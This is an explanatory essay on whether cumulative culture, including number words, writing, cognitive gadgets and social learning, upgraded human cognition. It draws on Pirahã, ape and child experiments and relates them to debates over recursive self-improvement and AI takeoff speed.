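# Cumulative culture as an earlier upgrade of human cognitive capacity

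## What does it mean to say that culture upgraded the human mind?

People learn most of what they know from other people, and occasionally someone adds something new. Over many thousands of years, these additions have included number words, writing, schools and the methods of science. Several schools of thought in anthropology, psychology and economics hold that these inventions made humans more capable thinkers without any change in their genes. People on both sides of the debate over how fast artificial intelligence could improve itself now cite this history as evidence.

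Arithmetic is a clear example. Suppose a woman with a pencil wants to multiply 2,347 by 5,168. She works out sixteen products of single digits, writes them in four rows, adds the columns and gets 12,129,296. She never has to hold more than a digit or two in her head. The method depends on place-value numerals, in which a digit's position determines whether it stands for ones, tens or hundreds.

Pirahã, the language of a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked fourteen Pirahã adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread on a table. They got 54 of 56 trials right when the spools stayed in view, in a row beside the balloons. They got 24 of 56 right when the experimenter first hid the row behind a folder, because it is hard to remember a quantity such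 as eight spools without being able to count them.

An inherited difference between brains is a poor explanation of this gap. The Pirahã adults understood what an exact match was, since they almost always produced one when the two rows ran side by side. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025) describes other Amazonian peoples whose languages traditionally had settled words only for "one" and "two". They are now coining longer number expressions and borrowing Spanish numerals, which requires no new genes. People can also succeed without number words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites work in which Aboriginal Australian children without words for large numbers did as well as English speakers from Melbourne by using the spatial layout of the objects.

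### Cumulative culture and the ratchet

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that builds up over generations until no one could invent it alone in a lifetime. The criterion that no one could invent it alone comes from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whom Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) quote at length in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* To live in the Kalahari desert, the !Kung San have to know which plants are edible in which season, where to find water, how to track game and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit live on Arctic ice with the same kind of brain but an entirely different body of knowledge. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) studied how 103 Stone Age practices could have survived from one generation to the next. They write that accumulated knowledge and skill far exceed the capacity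 of a whole generation, not only that of an individual.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello named the mechanism of cumulative culture the ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone comes up with a crude version of a tool or practice. Others copy it, perhaps unchanged for centuries, until somebody improves it and people copy the improved version instead. Copying matters as much as invention, because if nobody copies an improvement, the next person has to start again from the crude version.

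Mesoudi and Thornton reduce cumulative culture to four conditions. An individual or group changes its behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, producing successive improvements. This is a weaker standard than Boyd and Richerson's, and pigeons meet it. In one experiment, a homing pigeon learned a route over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, forming chains of five "generations". By the end, the birds in these chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or pairs that stayed together.

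However, the pigeons stop improving once their flight path is as short as it can get. Human culture has kept advancing, and Mesoudi and Thornton list some features that probably explain why. People join separate inventions together, and the share of patents that combine two or more earlier inventions has risen since 1870. Inventions also create new problems; for example, people had little reason to improve rubber tyres before there were cars.

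### Knowledge, tools and ways of thinking

People inherit roughly three kinds of things through culture. The first is knowledge, such as how to make a canoe. The second is tools, of which the most important for thinking are those that store or rearrange information, like a tally stick or a book. The third is ways of thinking, such as counting, reading, or running a controlled experiment, in which the experimenter changes one thing and holds everything else fixed.

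Two rough tests help distinguish an upgrade to the mind from a new tool or piece of knowledge. The first is whether people carry the ability with them. They can count anywhere, but if they lose a tool, they lose what it did for them. The second is whether the ability helps with many kinds of task. Counting helps people keep track of canoes, debts and the days until the new moon, while knowledge of canoes is of little use in settling a debt.

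Many inventions fit more than one category. Written numerals are marks on a surface, but they are useless without learned procedures, so someone multiplying with them needs both. Number words are even harder to classify. They are held in the mind, yet Frank and colleagues call them a "cognitive technology", a tool for keeping track of exact quantities, because in their view the words do not change a person's underlying sense of number.

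### Capacity with tools and without them

Cognitive capacity is the range of problems that a person or group can solve, and how quickly and reliably they solve them. A claim about it is hard to interpret without knowing whether the people had their tools. A schoolchild with paper can do a multiplication that almost no adult can do without it. The child would do far better than an unschooled adult if both had paper, but perhaps no better if neither did.

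Experimenters can even stop people from using a tool they carry in their heads. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, gave the balloon-matching tasks to twenty people in and around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had them repeat a radio news broadcast aloud as they worked, which kept them from counting under their breath. English speakers who were free to count made no errors.

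| Task | English speakers, free to count | English speakers, unable to count | Pirahã speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row of spools hidden behind a folder | 100% | 82% | 43% |
| Spools dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 100% | 47% | 33% |

Preventing the Americans from counting removed about four fifths of the gap between the groups on the cup task but only about a third on the hidden row. So number words explain much of the difference but not all of it. The experimenters suspected that the Americans had other strategies to fall back on, and noted that these participants also had a lifetime of formal education. Repeating the news may also have hurt their performance simply by distracting them.

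The answer also depends on whether one measures the capacity of individuals or of groups. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole. The city could manage its grain even though no single person in it could have done so. In their view, the great jumps in human intelligence were all new forms of social organisation, with no change to individual brains.

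"Culture upgraded the mind" can mean at least three things: that people with tools solve more problems, that organised groups do, or that a person who has been taught thinks better, even alone and without tools, than an untaught person would. Hardly anyone doubts the first two, but the third is much harder to show.

### A rough chronology

The table below lists the main upgrades in approximate order. Most of the early dates are weak.

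| Upgrade | Approximate date | How certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | At least 135,000 years ago | Very uncertain; possibly far older |
| Tallies | Oldest candidates up to 72,000 years old | Contested |
| Number words | Unknown | Speech leaves no remains |
| Writing | About 3400 BCE in Mesopotamia, 3300 BCE in Egypt | Good to within a century or so |
| Place-value notation | About 2000 BCE in Babylonia; decimal digits with a zero in India by the 600s CE | Approximate |
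| Printing | Woodblocks in China by the 700s CE; Gutenberg's press about 1450 | Good for Gutenberg, looser for China |
| Mass schooling | 1800s in Europe and North America, mostly 1900s elsewhere | Gradual, so no single date |
| Computers | 1940s for electronic machines | Good |

Language is an exception because both genes and culture contributed to it. Children learn words and grammar from the people around them, but they inherit the ability to do so. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, estimate the age of that ability from when human populations first split. Every living population has full language, so the capacity must be older than that split, which fifteen genetic studies together place at about 135,000 years ago, plus or minus 20,000. This is only the latest possible date for the capacity, and it doesn't establish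 when people began to talk. *On the antiquity of language* argues for a much earlier start, based on evidence about Neanderthals. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) report some genetic support for that view in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*. They found that certain stretches of DNA linked to language ability today had evolved before humans and Neanderthals diverged.

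Tallies are hard to distinguish from decoration. In *Identifying potential palaeolithic artificial memory systems via Spatial statistics*, Courtenay, d'Errico and colleagues (2025) examined nine marked bones, between about 72,000 and 12,000 years old, that archaeologists had proposed as memory aids. One clue that a row of notches is a tally is a change of cutting edge partway along, which suggests that somebody came back and added to it. Other researchers have repeatedly challenged such readings, and Courtenay and colleagues also advise caution.

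A similar dispute began in 2026 over engraved objects from caves in south-west Germany. Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026), in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, reported that the sequences of marks on these objects were about as complex as the earliest protocuneiform, the accounting script that preceded Mesopotamian writing. Sproat and Núñez, in *Symbolic precursors to writing*, replied that both sets of sequences are short, which by itself makes them statistically similar, and that the study did not compare them with patterns known to be ornamental. They note that the painted stars on Pennsylvania barns also look like a sign system by some of these measures. The objection seems right. Complexity alone cannot show that anyone was counting, though the engravings may well have meant something.

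Nobody knows whether number words came before or after tallies, so the order of those two rows in the table is a guess. A herder can cut one notch per animal without having a word for the total, so a tally doesn't prove that its maker had number words.

The dates become more certain with writing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans may have used these mysterious symbols to encode information* (2026) dates protocuneiform to 3500–3350 BCE, close to the 3400 BCE that Courtenay and colleagues give for the oldest writing. From this point on, the larger uncertainty is how widely inventions were used, since only a few people might use one for a very long time. Babylonian scribes had place value, but some two thousand years later the Romans wrote 137 as CXXXVII, a string of signs to be added up (the example is from *Origins of numbers*). English officials were still recording taxes on notched sticks in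 the 17th century.

### Improving the improver

"Improving the improver" means making whoever or whatever produces improvements better at producing them. For example, a better way of testing hulls helps every later canoe-builder find better hulls more quickly, whereas a better hull just makes a canoe faster.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system repeatedly improves its own means of improving. The phrase comes from discussions of AI, and the idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, distinguishes it from plain self-improvement, in which a system gets better but not at improving itself. Some writers use the term very broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026)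 applies it even where humans still do nearly all of the work, or where the gains soon taper off. Whether the term fits human culture is disputed. The main objection, raised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that writing and science left the human brain much as it was.

A third term, growth mode, comes from economic history and means a long period in which the world economy or population grows at a roughly steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes. Under hunting and gathering, output doubled about every 224,000 years. Under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BCE, it doubled about every 900 years. For industry, Hanson's preferred model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years. The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years at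 the time, which he attributed to an unfinished transition. The prehistoric figures rest on rough guesses at population, so only their order of magnitude deserves much trust.

Hanson's growth modes do not always match upgrades to thinking. Neither writing nor printing has its own mode. A change of mode shows that total output began to grow faster, which may or may not have been because of better thinking.

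### Three questions for every upgrade

**Does the invention help with new problems?** Some inventions only ever do one job, while others prove useful for very different ones. Mesoudi and Thornton mention shipbuilders who hung rudders on the kind of iron hinge already used for cathedral doors. Ways of thinking ought to help with new problems, but that needs evidence, because a person may learn to count money and still not think of counting anything else.

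**Does culture raise the rate at which people find further upgrades?** An invention can be very useful without changing that rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) makes the question exact by borrowing a number from nuclear physics, *k*, which here is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement brings about in the next round. If *k* is ½, a gain of 1 leads to further gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the total never passes 2. If *k* is above 1, each round brings more improvement than the last. Culture can also lower *k*. In some of the models that Mesoudi and Thornton review, progress slows because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything.

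A round runs from one upgrade to the next one it helps bring about, and Forethought calls its length the generation time. Generation time strongly affects how fast a process grows, as the first nuclear reactor shows. In the reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more (*k* = 1.0006). Output doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrive late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In culture, a round may require people to invent a technique, teach it to children, and wait for those children to grow up and invent something themselves. It can also take far longer than that. Mesopotamian scribes were keeping written accounts by about 3400 BCE, but no large country taught most of its children to read until some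 five thousand years later.

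## Does culture change how people think, or only what they know?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn from one another how to think as well as what to think. She uses the term "cognitive gadget" for a mental mechanism that each learner builds through cultural learning rather than inheriting it genetically. Reading is the clearest example. Heyes points out in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019) that writing was invented too recently for humans to have evolved genes for reading.

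Many researchers agree that culture produced elaborate skills, tools and institutions. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (2020) notes that Heyes is distinctive in claiming that culture also changed how the mind functions. Heyes argues that culture built language, imitation and mindreading, which is psychologists' name for working out what other people think, want and feel. People use these abilities to learn everything else from each other, so if culture built them, it improved people's ability to acquire culture. That would be an early case of a process improving the abilities it depends on.

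### The starter kit

Heyes thinks that genetic evolution made only modest changes to our ancestors' minds. She calls the result a "starter kit". It includes a friendlier temperament. Studies of domesticated animals, and the less masculine shape of human skulls over the last 200,000 years, suggest to her that selection made people less aggressive. The kit also includes attention to other people. Newborns follow a triangle of dark blobs for longer when it is arranged like a face than when it is upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds of similar pitch. Finally, humans have stronger general learning. They probably form associations faster than other apes, and they have better working memory and self-control.

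This kit includes no mechanisms specifically for imitating or reading minds. Children build those from general learning and a great deal of contact with other people. Gaze-following shows how this could work. A baby who likes faces looks at its mother's eyes. When she meets the baby's gaze and then looks at something else, that thing is often interesting. Reinforcement learning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, can teach the baby to look where she looks. Adults can then direct the baby's attention, so it learns more from them.

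Heyes distinguishes inherited skills from learned ones by asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to account for the skill. Genes must supply any information that is missing. If none is missing, the child could have learned the skill, and it should vary with people's experience.

### More students, not just more babies

Heyes argues that imitation and mindreading work well, though nobody designed them, because natural selection acts on culture. People differ slightly in how they imitate or read minds, and they pass their own version on to those who learn from them. A version can spread because the people who use it have more students, even if they have no more children than anyone else.

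Heyes imagines two groups, one of which can copy a wider range of whole-body movements. Its members are better at dancing together, stalking game and throwing spears. The group attracts more people or splits into more daughter groups, and its version of imitation spreads with it. In a commentary published with her précis, Paul Smaldino and Michael Spivey noted that the better version would win in this example even without groups. Heyes conceded that her book says relatively little about how the selection would work. She argues for cultural selection mostly by elimination, on the grounds that neither genes nor design explains why these mechanisms do their jobs well.

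Heyes also borrows a metaphor from Thomas Aquinas, in which beliefs, skills and artefacts are the grist of the mind and the mechanisms that process them are its mills. A mechanism for reading aloud, for example, is a mill because it turns letters into speech whatever the text is about. In his commentary, the psychologist Andrew Whiten asked why an ancient Egyptian's religious beliefs would not also count as a mill, since they surely shaped how the person reasoned. Heyes admitted that the metaphor is far from perfect. What people know and how they think are easy to tell apart at the extremes, but a sufficiently general belief can partly function as a way of thinking.

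### Three rival accounts

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that genes or culture did everything. The disagreement is about where the specialised mechanisms came from.

| Account | Inherited in the genes | Learned from other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive instincts (Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists) | Specialised mechanisms for language, mindreading and so on | Mainly content, such as the words of a particular language |
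| Shared intentionality (Michael Tomasello) | An ability and a wish to share attention and goals | Further skills that grow out of cooperating with others |
| Gene-culture coevolution (Joseph Henrich) | Abilities and biases for learning from others, which evolved as there was more culture to learn | Knowledge and skills, which in turn affect which genes are favoured |
| Cognitive gadgets (Cecilia Heyes) | The starter kit | Specialised mechanisms as well as content |

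Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, defend Tomasello's position. They emphasise joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so together. It appears at around age one, and they argue that language learning and mindreading develop from it. They ask why apes lack joint attention if a liking for faces and some reinforcement learning are enough to produce it. Heyes could reply that apes also lack the human starter kit, but she would then need to show that such small differences are enough to produce joint attention.

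Heyes and Henrich disagree about how people choose whom to learn from. Henrich thinks humans evolved a tendency to copy people with prestige. Heyes thinks animals and young children mostly just learn more from whomever they pay more attention to. Older children and adults can also follow explicit rules, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet, and she thinks they learn these rules from other people. The rules do seem to vary between societies. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. However, an inherited tendency to copy successful people could produce the same pattern if societies differ in what they count as success.

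The evidence on Henrich's side has a gap too. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* (2022) sorts the research into mathematical models, experiments on how adults copy, and experiments in which infants copy pointless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. It notes that most of this work does not directly examine cognition. The research gives good evidence that people copy readily, but much less about the mechanism that makes them do so.

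### Imitation

A boy who sees men standing with their hands behind their backs can copy them, although he cannot see his own hands there. He somehow turns the sight of another body into a movement of his own. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborn babies could copy facial expressions and hand movements, which led many psychologists to conclude that this ability is innate.

Heyes thinks that children learn to imitate by linking the sight of each movement with making it, one movement at a time. When a baby watches its own hand close, it sees and makes the movement at the same time, and the two become associated. For movements the baby can't see directly, such as its own smile, the link can come from mirrors, from adults who copy the baby, or from moving in time with other people. Once a child has enough links, it can copy new sequences of familiar movements, much as a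 speaker can understand a new sentence made up of familiar words.

Heyes's main evidence comes from training experiments. People have some tendency to copy the movements they see, but usually not those of robots. In a 2005 experiment by Press and colleagues, which she describes, adults briefly made movements while watching a robot make similar ones. Afterwards they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. Other training has abolished imitation or even reversed it. The skill is also narrow. People who had watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs.

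These results are expected if imitation depends on learned links between particular sights and particular movements. But they show only that experience can change imitation in people who already have it, not that experience created it. Heyes accepts that the second claim is an inference to the best explanation. In their commentary, Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argued that self-control and mental flexibility are also gadgets, rather than part of the starter kit, because training changes them too. Heyes found this plausible. But inherited mechanisms may also be trainable, so being trainable could be poor evidence of a cultural origin.

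The evidence from newborns has moved in her favour, making the most famous argument for an imitation instinct much weaker. A 2016 study by Oostenbroek and colleagues followed babies over time and found no imitation of any of the eleven gestures it tested. The philosopher Rachael Brown, in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, reports that a 2021 meta-analysis by Davis and colleagues also found no clear evidence of newborn imitation, although it could not rule out the studies' methods as the reason. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (2022), a cross-species review, likewise concludes that imitation develops during infancy and childhood, largely through general learning.

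Whiten doubted that babies get the experience they would need, because parents spend most of their time doing things that do not match what the baby is doing. He also asked whether parents really copy a toddler's limb movements. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* (2020) states that adults frequently imitate infants during the first year. This partly answers his question, but a parent who returns a smile does not teach a child to clasp its hands behind its back.

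Lindsey Powell accepted that children learn to imitate but questioned whether cultural selection played any part. In her commentary she argued that people imitate babies, and reward babies for imitating, because imitation is a sign of friendly interest. Heyes replied that many of the studies behind this view had not separated being copied from getting a prompt response. More recent experiments give Powell some support. In *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* (2024), twelve-month-olds watched one character imitate another. When the imitated character later showed distress, the infants looked first and longest at its imitator, as if they expected a response. They showed no such expectation when a newcomer was upset. So infants treat imitation as a sign of a relationship, but the experiments don't establish that this is why they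 learn to imitate.

### Mindreading

Psychologists often measure mindreading with a false-belief test. A child sees a character put a toy in a box and leave, and then somebody moves the toy. To say where the character will look, the child has to distinguish what the character believes from what is true.

Heyes argues that children learn to do this largely through conversation about minds. Her best evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children at special schools developed a new sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) compared signers who learned the language when it had very few signs for mental states with a later cohort who learned it when it had more. The first cohort did worse on false-belief tests despite being ten years older. If people could work out false belief by introspection or by watching others, those extra ten years should have helped. Another commentary, by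 Rita McNamara and Tia Neha, cites the same study as evidence that individual signers improved as they learned mental-state terms, which makes it less likely that the two cohorts simply differed in ability.

Other studies of deaf people mostly support the idea that watching is not enough. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults who communicate with their own gestures because they never learned a conventional language. These adults did not understand false belief, despite a lifetime of watching other people interact. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes deaf children who had hearing parents and whose language was several years late. Their understanding of false belief was also late, even on tests that used almost no words, so misunderstood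 instructions were probably not the cause.

It is less clear which part of language matters. In those children, both vocabulary and the understanding of sentences like "she thinks that the toy is in the box" predicted success, so grammar, or language in general, may matter rather than what adults say about minds. By contrast, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) reports a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their scores. However, that study included few native signers and used harder problems, such as double bluffs, and the scores may have depended on how well participants read the questions.

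Infants pose a different problem, because where they look in some experiments suggests that they anticipate what a person with a false belief will do, long before anyone could have explained beliefs to them. Heyes thinks these results come from either a separate, simpler system or a response to features such as movement and colour. In support, she cites findings that a demanding second task disrupts deliberate mindreading but not the automatic kind.

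She also compares mindreading with reading print. Both develop slowly and rely on specialised brain areas, and particular developmental disorders impair each of them. Nichols and colleagues object that the same is true of the precision grip, with which people pick up small objects between finger and thumb, and which nobody thinks children need to be taught. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it does not address the Nicaraguan evidence.

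I think McNamara and Neha make a more damaging point about the analogy between mindreading and reading. In some societies, people consider it improper to discuss what is in another person's mind, yet children there still pass false-belief tests, though later on average. If mindreading were like reading, these children should fail to acquire it, because nobody learns to read in a society without writing. Heyes welcomed the cross-cultural evidence in her reply but did not explain this result. Together, the studies strongly support the claim that language greatly affects when and how well people read minds, but they offer much weaker support for the claim that children need deliberate instruction.

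### Instincts, gadgets and the middle ground

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks the debate is misconceived. He notes in his commentary that cooking varies from one culture to another but caters to evolved tastes everywhere, and he expects most human cognitive skills to lie between the genetic and cultural extremes too. Heyes agrees that there is a continuum, but she objects that critics retreat to the middle without saying how anyone could measure what genes and culture each contribute, which would require varying one or the other.

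Twin studies do little to settle whether culture changes how people think, because they address why people differ from each other, which is a separate question from how an ability arose. Marco Del Giudice pointed out that Heyes's book had misreported one such study. The book said that identical twins were no more alike in imitation than fraternal twins, but the study had found that they were more alike and had attributed about 30% of the variation between children to genes. Heyes admitted the mistake and said that her case rested on the training experiments. Del Giudice also noted that genes account for 40–50% of the variation in interest and aptitude for chess, which is a cultural invention. Conversely, a trait that everyone inherits in the same form would show almost no genetic variation.

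If everyone needs an ability, selection should favour genes that make it quicker to learn. This process, called genetic assimilation, should gradually turn useful gadgets into instincts, but Heyes found no evidence that it had happened. Her explanation is that gadgets have to keep up with languages, rituals and social groups that change faster than genes can.

Brown doubts that gadgets could change so fast. She argues that a gadget would evolve more like the human forelimb than like the bow and arrow. People have limited insight into how their own mindreading works, and it is bound up with much else in the body and brain, so it is harder to improve than a bow. Brown does not think this refutes Heyes, but it matters for whether culture improved people's ability to make further improvements, because an ability can be entirely cultural and still improve very slowly.

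Teaching may be the gadget that would matter most for that question. Nichols and colleagues complained that Heyes relied on teaching without explaining what it is. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) proposes that children learn to teach by watching and interacting with more experienced teachers, and that they build the skill from older abilities, such as noticing how a beginner's performance differs from an expert's. If this is right, a society can get better at producing teachers, and those teachers can pass on everything else more effectively. For now this is mainly a hypothesis about how teaching develops.

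### Could people lose a way of thinking?

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the growth modes, was impressed by Heyes's book. He writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he long believed people have "cavemen minds in a modern world", mostly fixed by their DNA hundreds of thousands of years ago. He now thinks human nature may be much younger and more changeable. Since people gained some of their mental abilities only a few thousand years ago, others might not be much older, and some might have arisen and disappeared several times. He expects more room for rapid change in future, even without new technology, and more danger if cultural drift destroys these abilities.

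Hanson reasons that cultural evolution is so much more powerful than genetic evolution that anything which could have evolved culturally probably did. Brown's argument gives some reason to doubt this starting assumption. One reader of Hanson's post also objected that a capacity to acquire gadgets need not make the process fast or the mind endlessly malleable. Heyes herself suggests a much earlier start, around 250,000 years ago, when changes in population may have set off the cultural evolution of thinking. An early date also fits better with every living population having language.

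In *New thoughts on thinking*, a 2018 interview in The Psychologist, Heyes called human minds "more agile, but also more fragile" than people had thought, because a war or an epidemic could destroy the means of acquiring know-how along with the know-how itself. Some abilities would be easier to recover than others. If Powell is right, imitation would return within a generation, since babies and friendly adults would be enough to rebuild it. Literacy would be far harder to recover. Mindreading may be somewhere in between. The first Nicaraguan signers, who had no older signers to learn from, did poorly on false-belief tests, but a cohort only ten years younger did better.

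## Was it better brains or culture that set humans apart from other apes?

Humans have brains roughly three times as large as those of other great apes, and they alone among apes have a vast stock of knowledge from earlier generations. If bigger brains account for most of the difference in ability, culture is a weak precedent for upgrading a mind, because the upgrade was genetic, and writing and science are simply what such a brain eventually produces. The precedent is strong if culture accounts for most of the difference, because human minds then became far more capable while the brain stayed much the same.

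The most direct test would be to raise children without any culture, which would be unethical. Researchers have instead compared apes with young children, who have human brains but have not yet learned much from their culture.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities is larger. The other six were about dealing with other individuals. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on three of the tasks.

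| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Getting an out-of-reach reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans were just generally more intelligent, the children should have been ahead in both areas. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these to learn most of their other skills. This is a difference in brains, but its benefits come mainly through culture. Heyes would add that the children had already had two years to build social skills from her "starter kit".

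The equal scores on the physical tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched animals four times their age. By the age of ten, a human brain may contribute much more to physical reasoning, although schooling will have contributed too. The children also outscored both ape species on three of the four cause-and-effect tasks. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

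### Puzzle boxes

A second experiment tested whether groups could build on their own earlier solutions. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) designed a box that opened in three stages. Sliding a door gave access to a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further, giving access to apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still, giving access to a grape. Children got stickers instead, with better ones at each stage.

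Thirty-three chimpanzees, in four groups, had the box for 30 hours. Four got as far as the second stage and one reached the third. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. The experimenters also trained one chimpanzee in each of four more groups to work all three stages, but the others in those groups did little better than the chimpanzees in the first four.

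The children worked on the box together. They gave each other instructions, copied each other's moves and, on 215 occasions, gave away stickers they had won. The experimenters saw no teaching or giving among the chimpanzees or monkeys. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had been given stickers or had mostly copied others, but this was true of only one of the eight children who solved nothing.

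Dean and colleagues infer that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success. They argue that being good at the task would not lead other children to teach you. But time spent at the box might explain both the help and the success, since a child who stays longer gets more practice as well as more instructions and gifts. This concern is more serious because the children who lost the most stickers to others also tended to get furthest, and losing stickers presumably did not help them.

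A later study, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), concludes that the box tests cumulative culture if the term means a process of successive improvements, but not if it means a product that nobody could invent alone.

Two experiments published in 2024 came closer to that stricter standard. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave a kind of vending machine to 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get some peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer back. None of them managed it in three months. The experimenters then trained one female in each group, and over the next two months 14 others learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successes. Watching was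 often not enough, and one chimpanzee, Renate, never solved it despite seeing 406 successes.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in an insect. To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab that turned the lid. No bee in three untrained colonies opened the box in 12 to 24 days. When the experimenters paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones, five learned to open it, and two of those became proficient.

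These results show that some animals can learn from each other what they do not work out alone within weeks or months. They don't show animals accumulating inventions, because humans supplied the invention both times. Bridges and colleagues could not train their demonstrators without putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. It is also unclear whether the chimpanzees copied the technique or only noticed that the balls and the drawer mattered and worked out the rest. Another study at the same sanctuary, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone flakes, even after full demonstrations.

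### Accumulation in the wild

Some wild animals seem to improve on what earlier generations did. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where earlier herds had died out. The newcomers did not migrate at first, but over decades their spring migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grass on higher slopes at the right time. Japanese macaques began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953 and within a decade were washing them in the sea between bites, possibly for the taste. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* notes that researchers still dispute whether such cases count as cumulative culture.

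Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that other species have cumulative change and faithful transmission. They conclude that neither is likely to explain human dominance, and propose that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Sheep migrations and homing pigeon routes can improve only up to a point. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, so a tradition can last a very long time without leading to anything like human technology.

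If Morgan and Feldman are right, asking when humans began to accumulate culture is less useful than asking why they did not run out of things to add. The reason could still be better brains, since an animal that cannot combine ideas freely, or put them into words, will have little to pass on however well it copies.

### Two readings of the gap

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that the brain made the crucial difference. The human brain is much larger than a chimpanzee's, and no amount of teaching turns a chimpanzee into a scientist. Brains also use a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge them only while the extra tissue improves fitness enough to make up for the energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for some two million years, which suggests to him that the benefits of better brains were not diminishing sharply.

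The argument from teaching shows that a human brain is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The experiments support the argument, because the apes gained little from demonstrations. But an untaught human would not become a scientist either, and Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

Brain size alone is an awkward explanation because similar increases had very different results. The blogger Scott Alexander, summarising Yudkowsky's views in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. So something must have crossed a threshold. Yudkowsky thinks it was the generality of the brain, but it could equally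 have been the ability to keep what others had learned. Culture may also explain why increases in brain size did not bring diminishing returns, if it gave each larger brain more to learn.

Henrich argues that culture set humans apart, and that without the knowledge they get from others, individual humans are not much more intelligent than other apes. Hanson emphasises that humans can share useful ideas. Chimpanzees could not get early humans' useful brain changes because genes do not cross between species, but ideas spread between human groups through imitation and talk, which limits how far ahead the inventors can get. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would improve by rewriting their own cognitive machinery, which humans could not copy into their heads.

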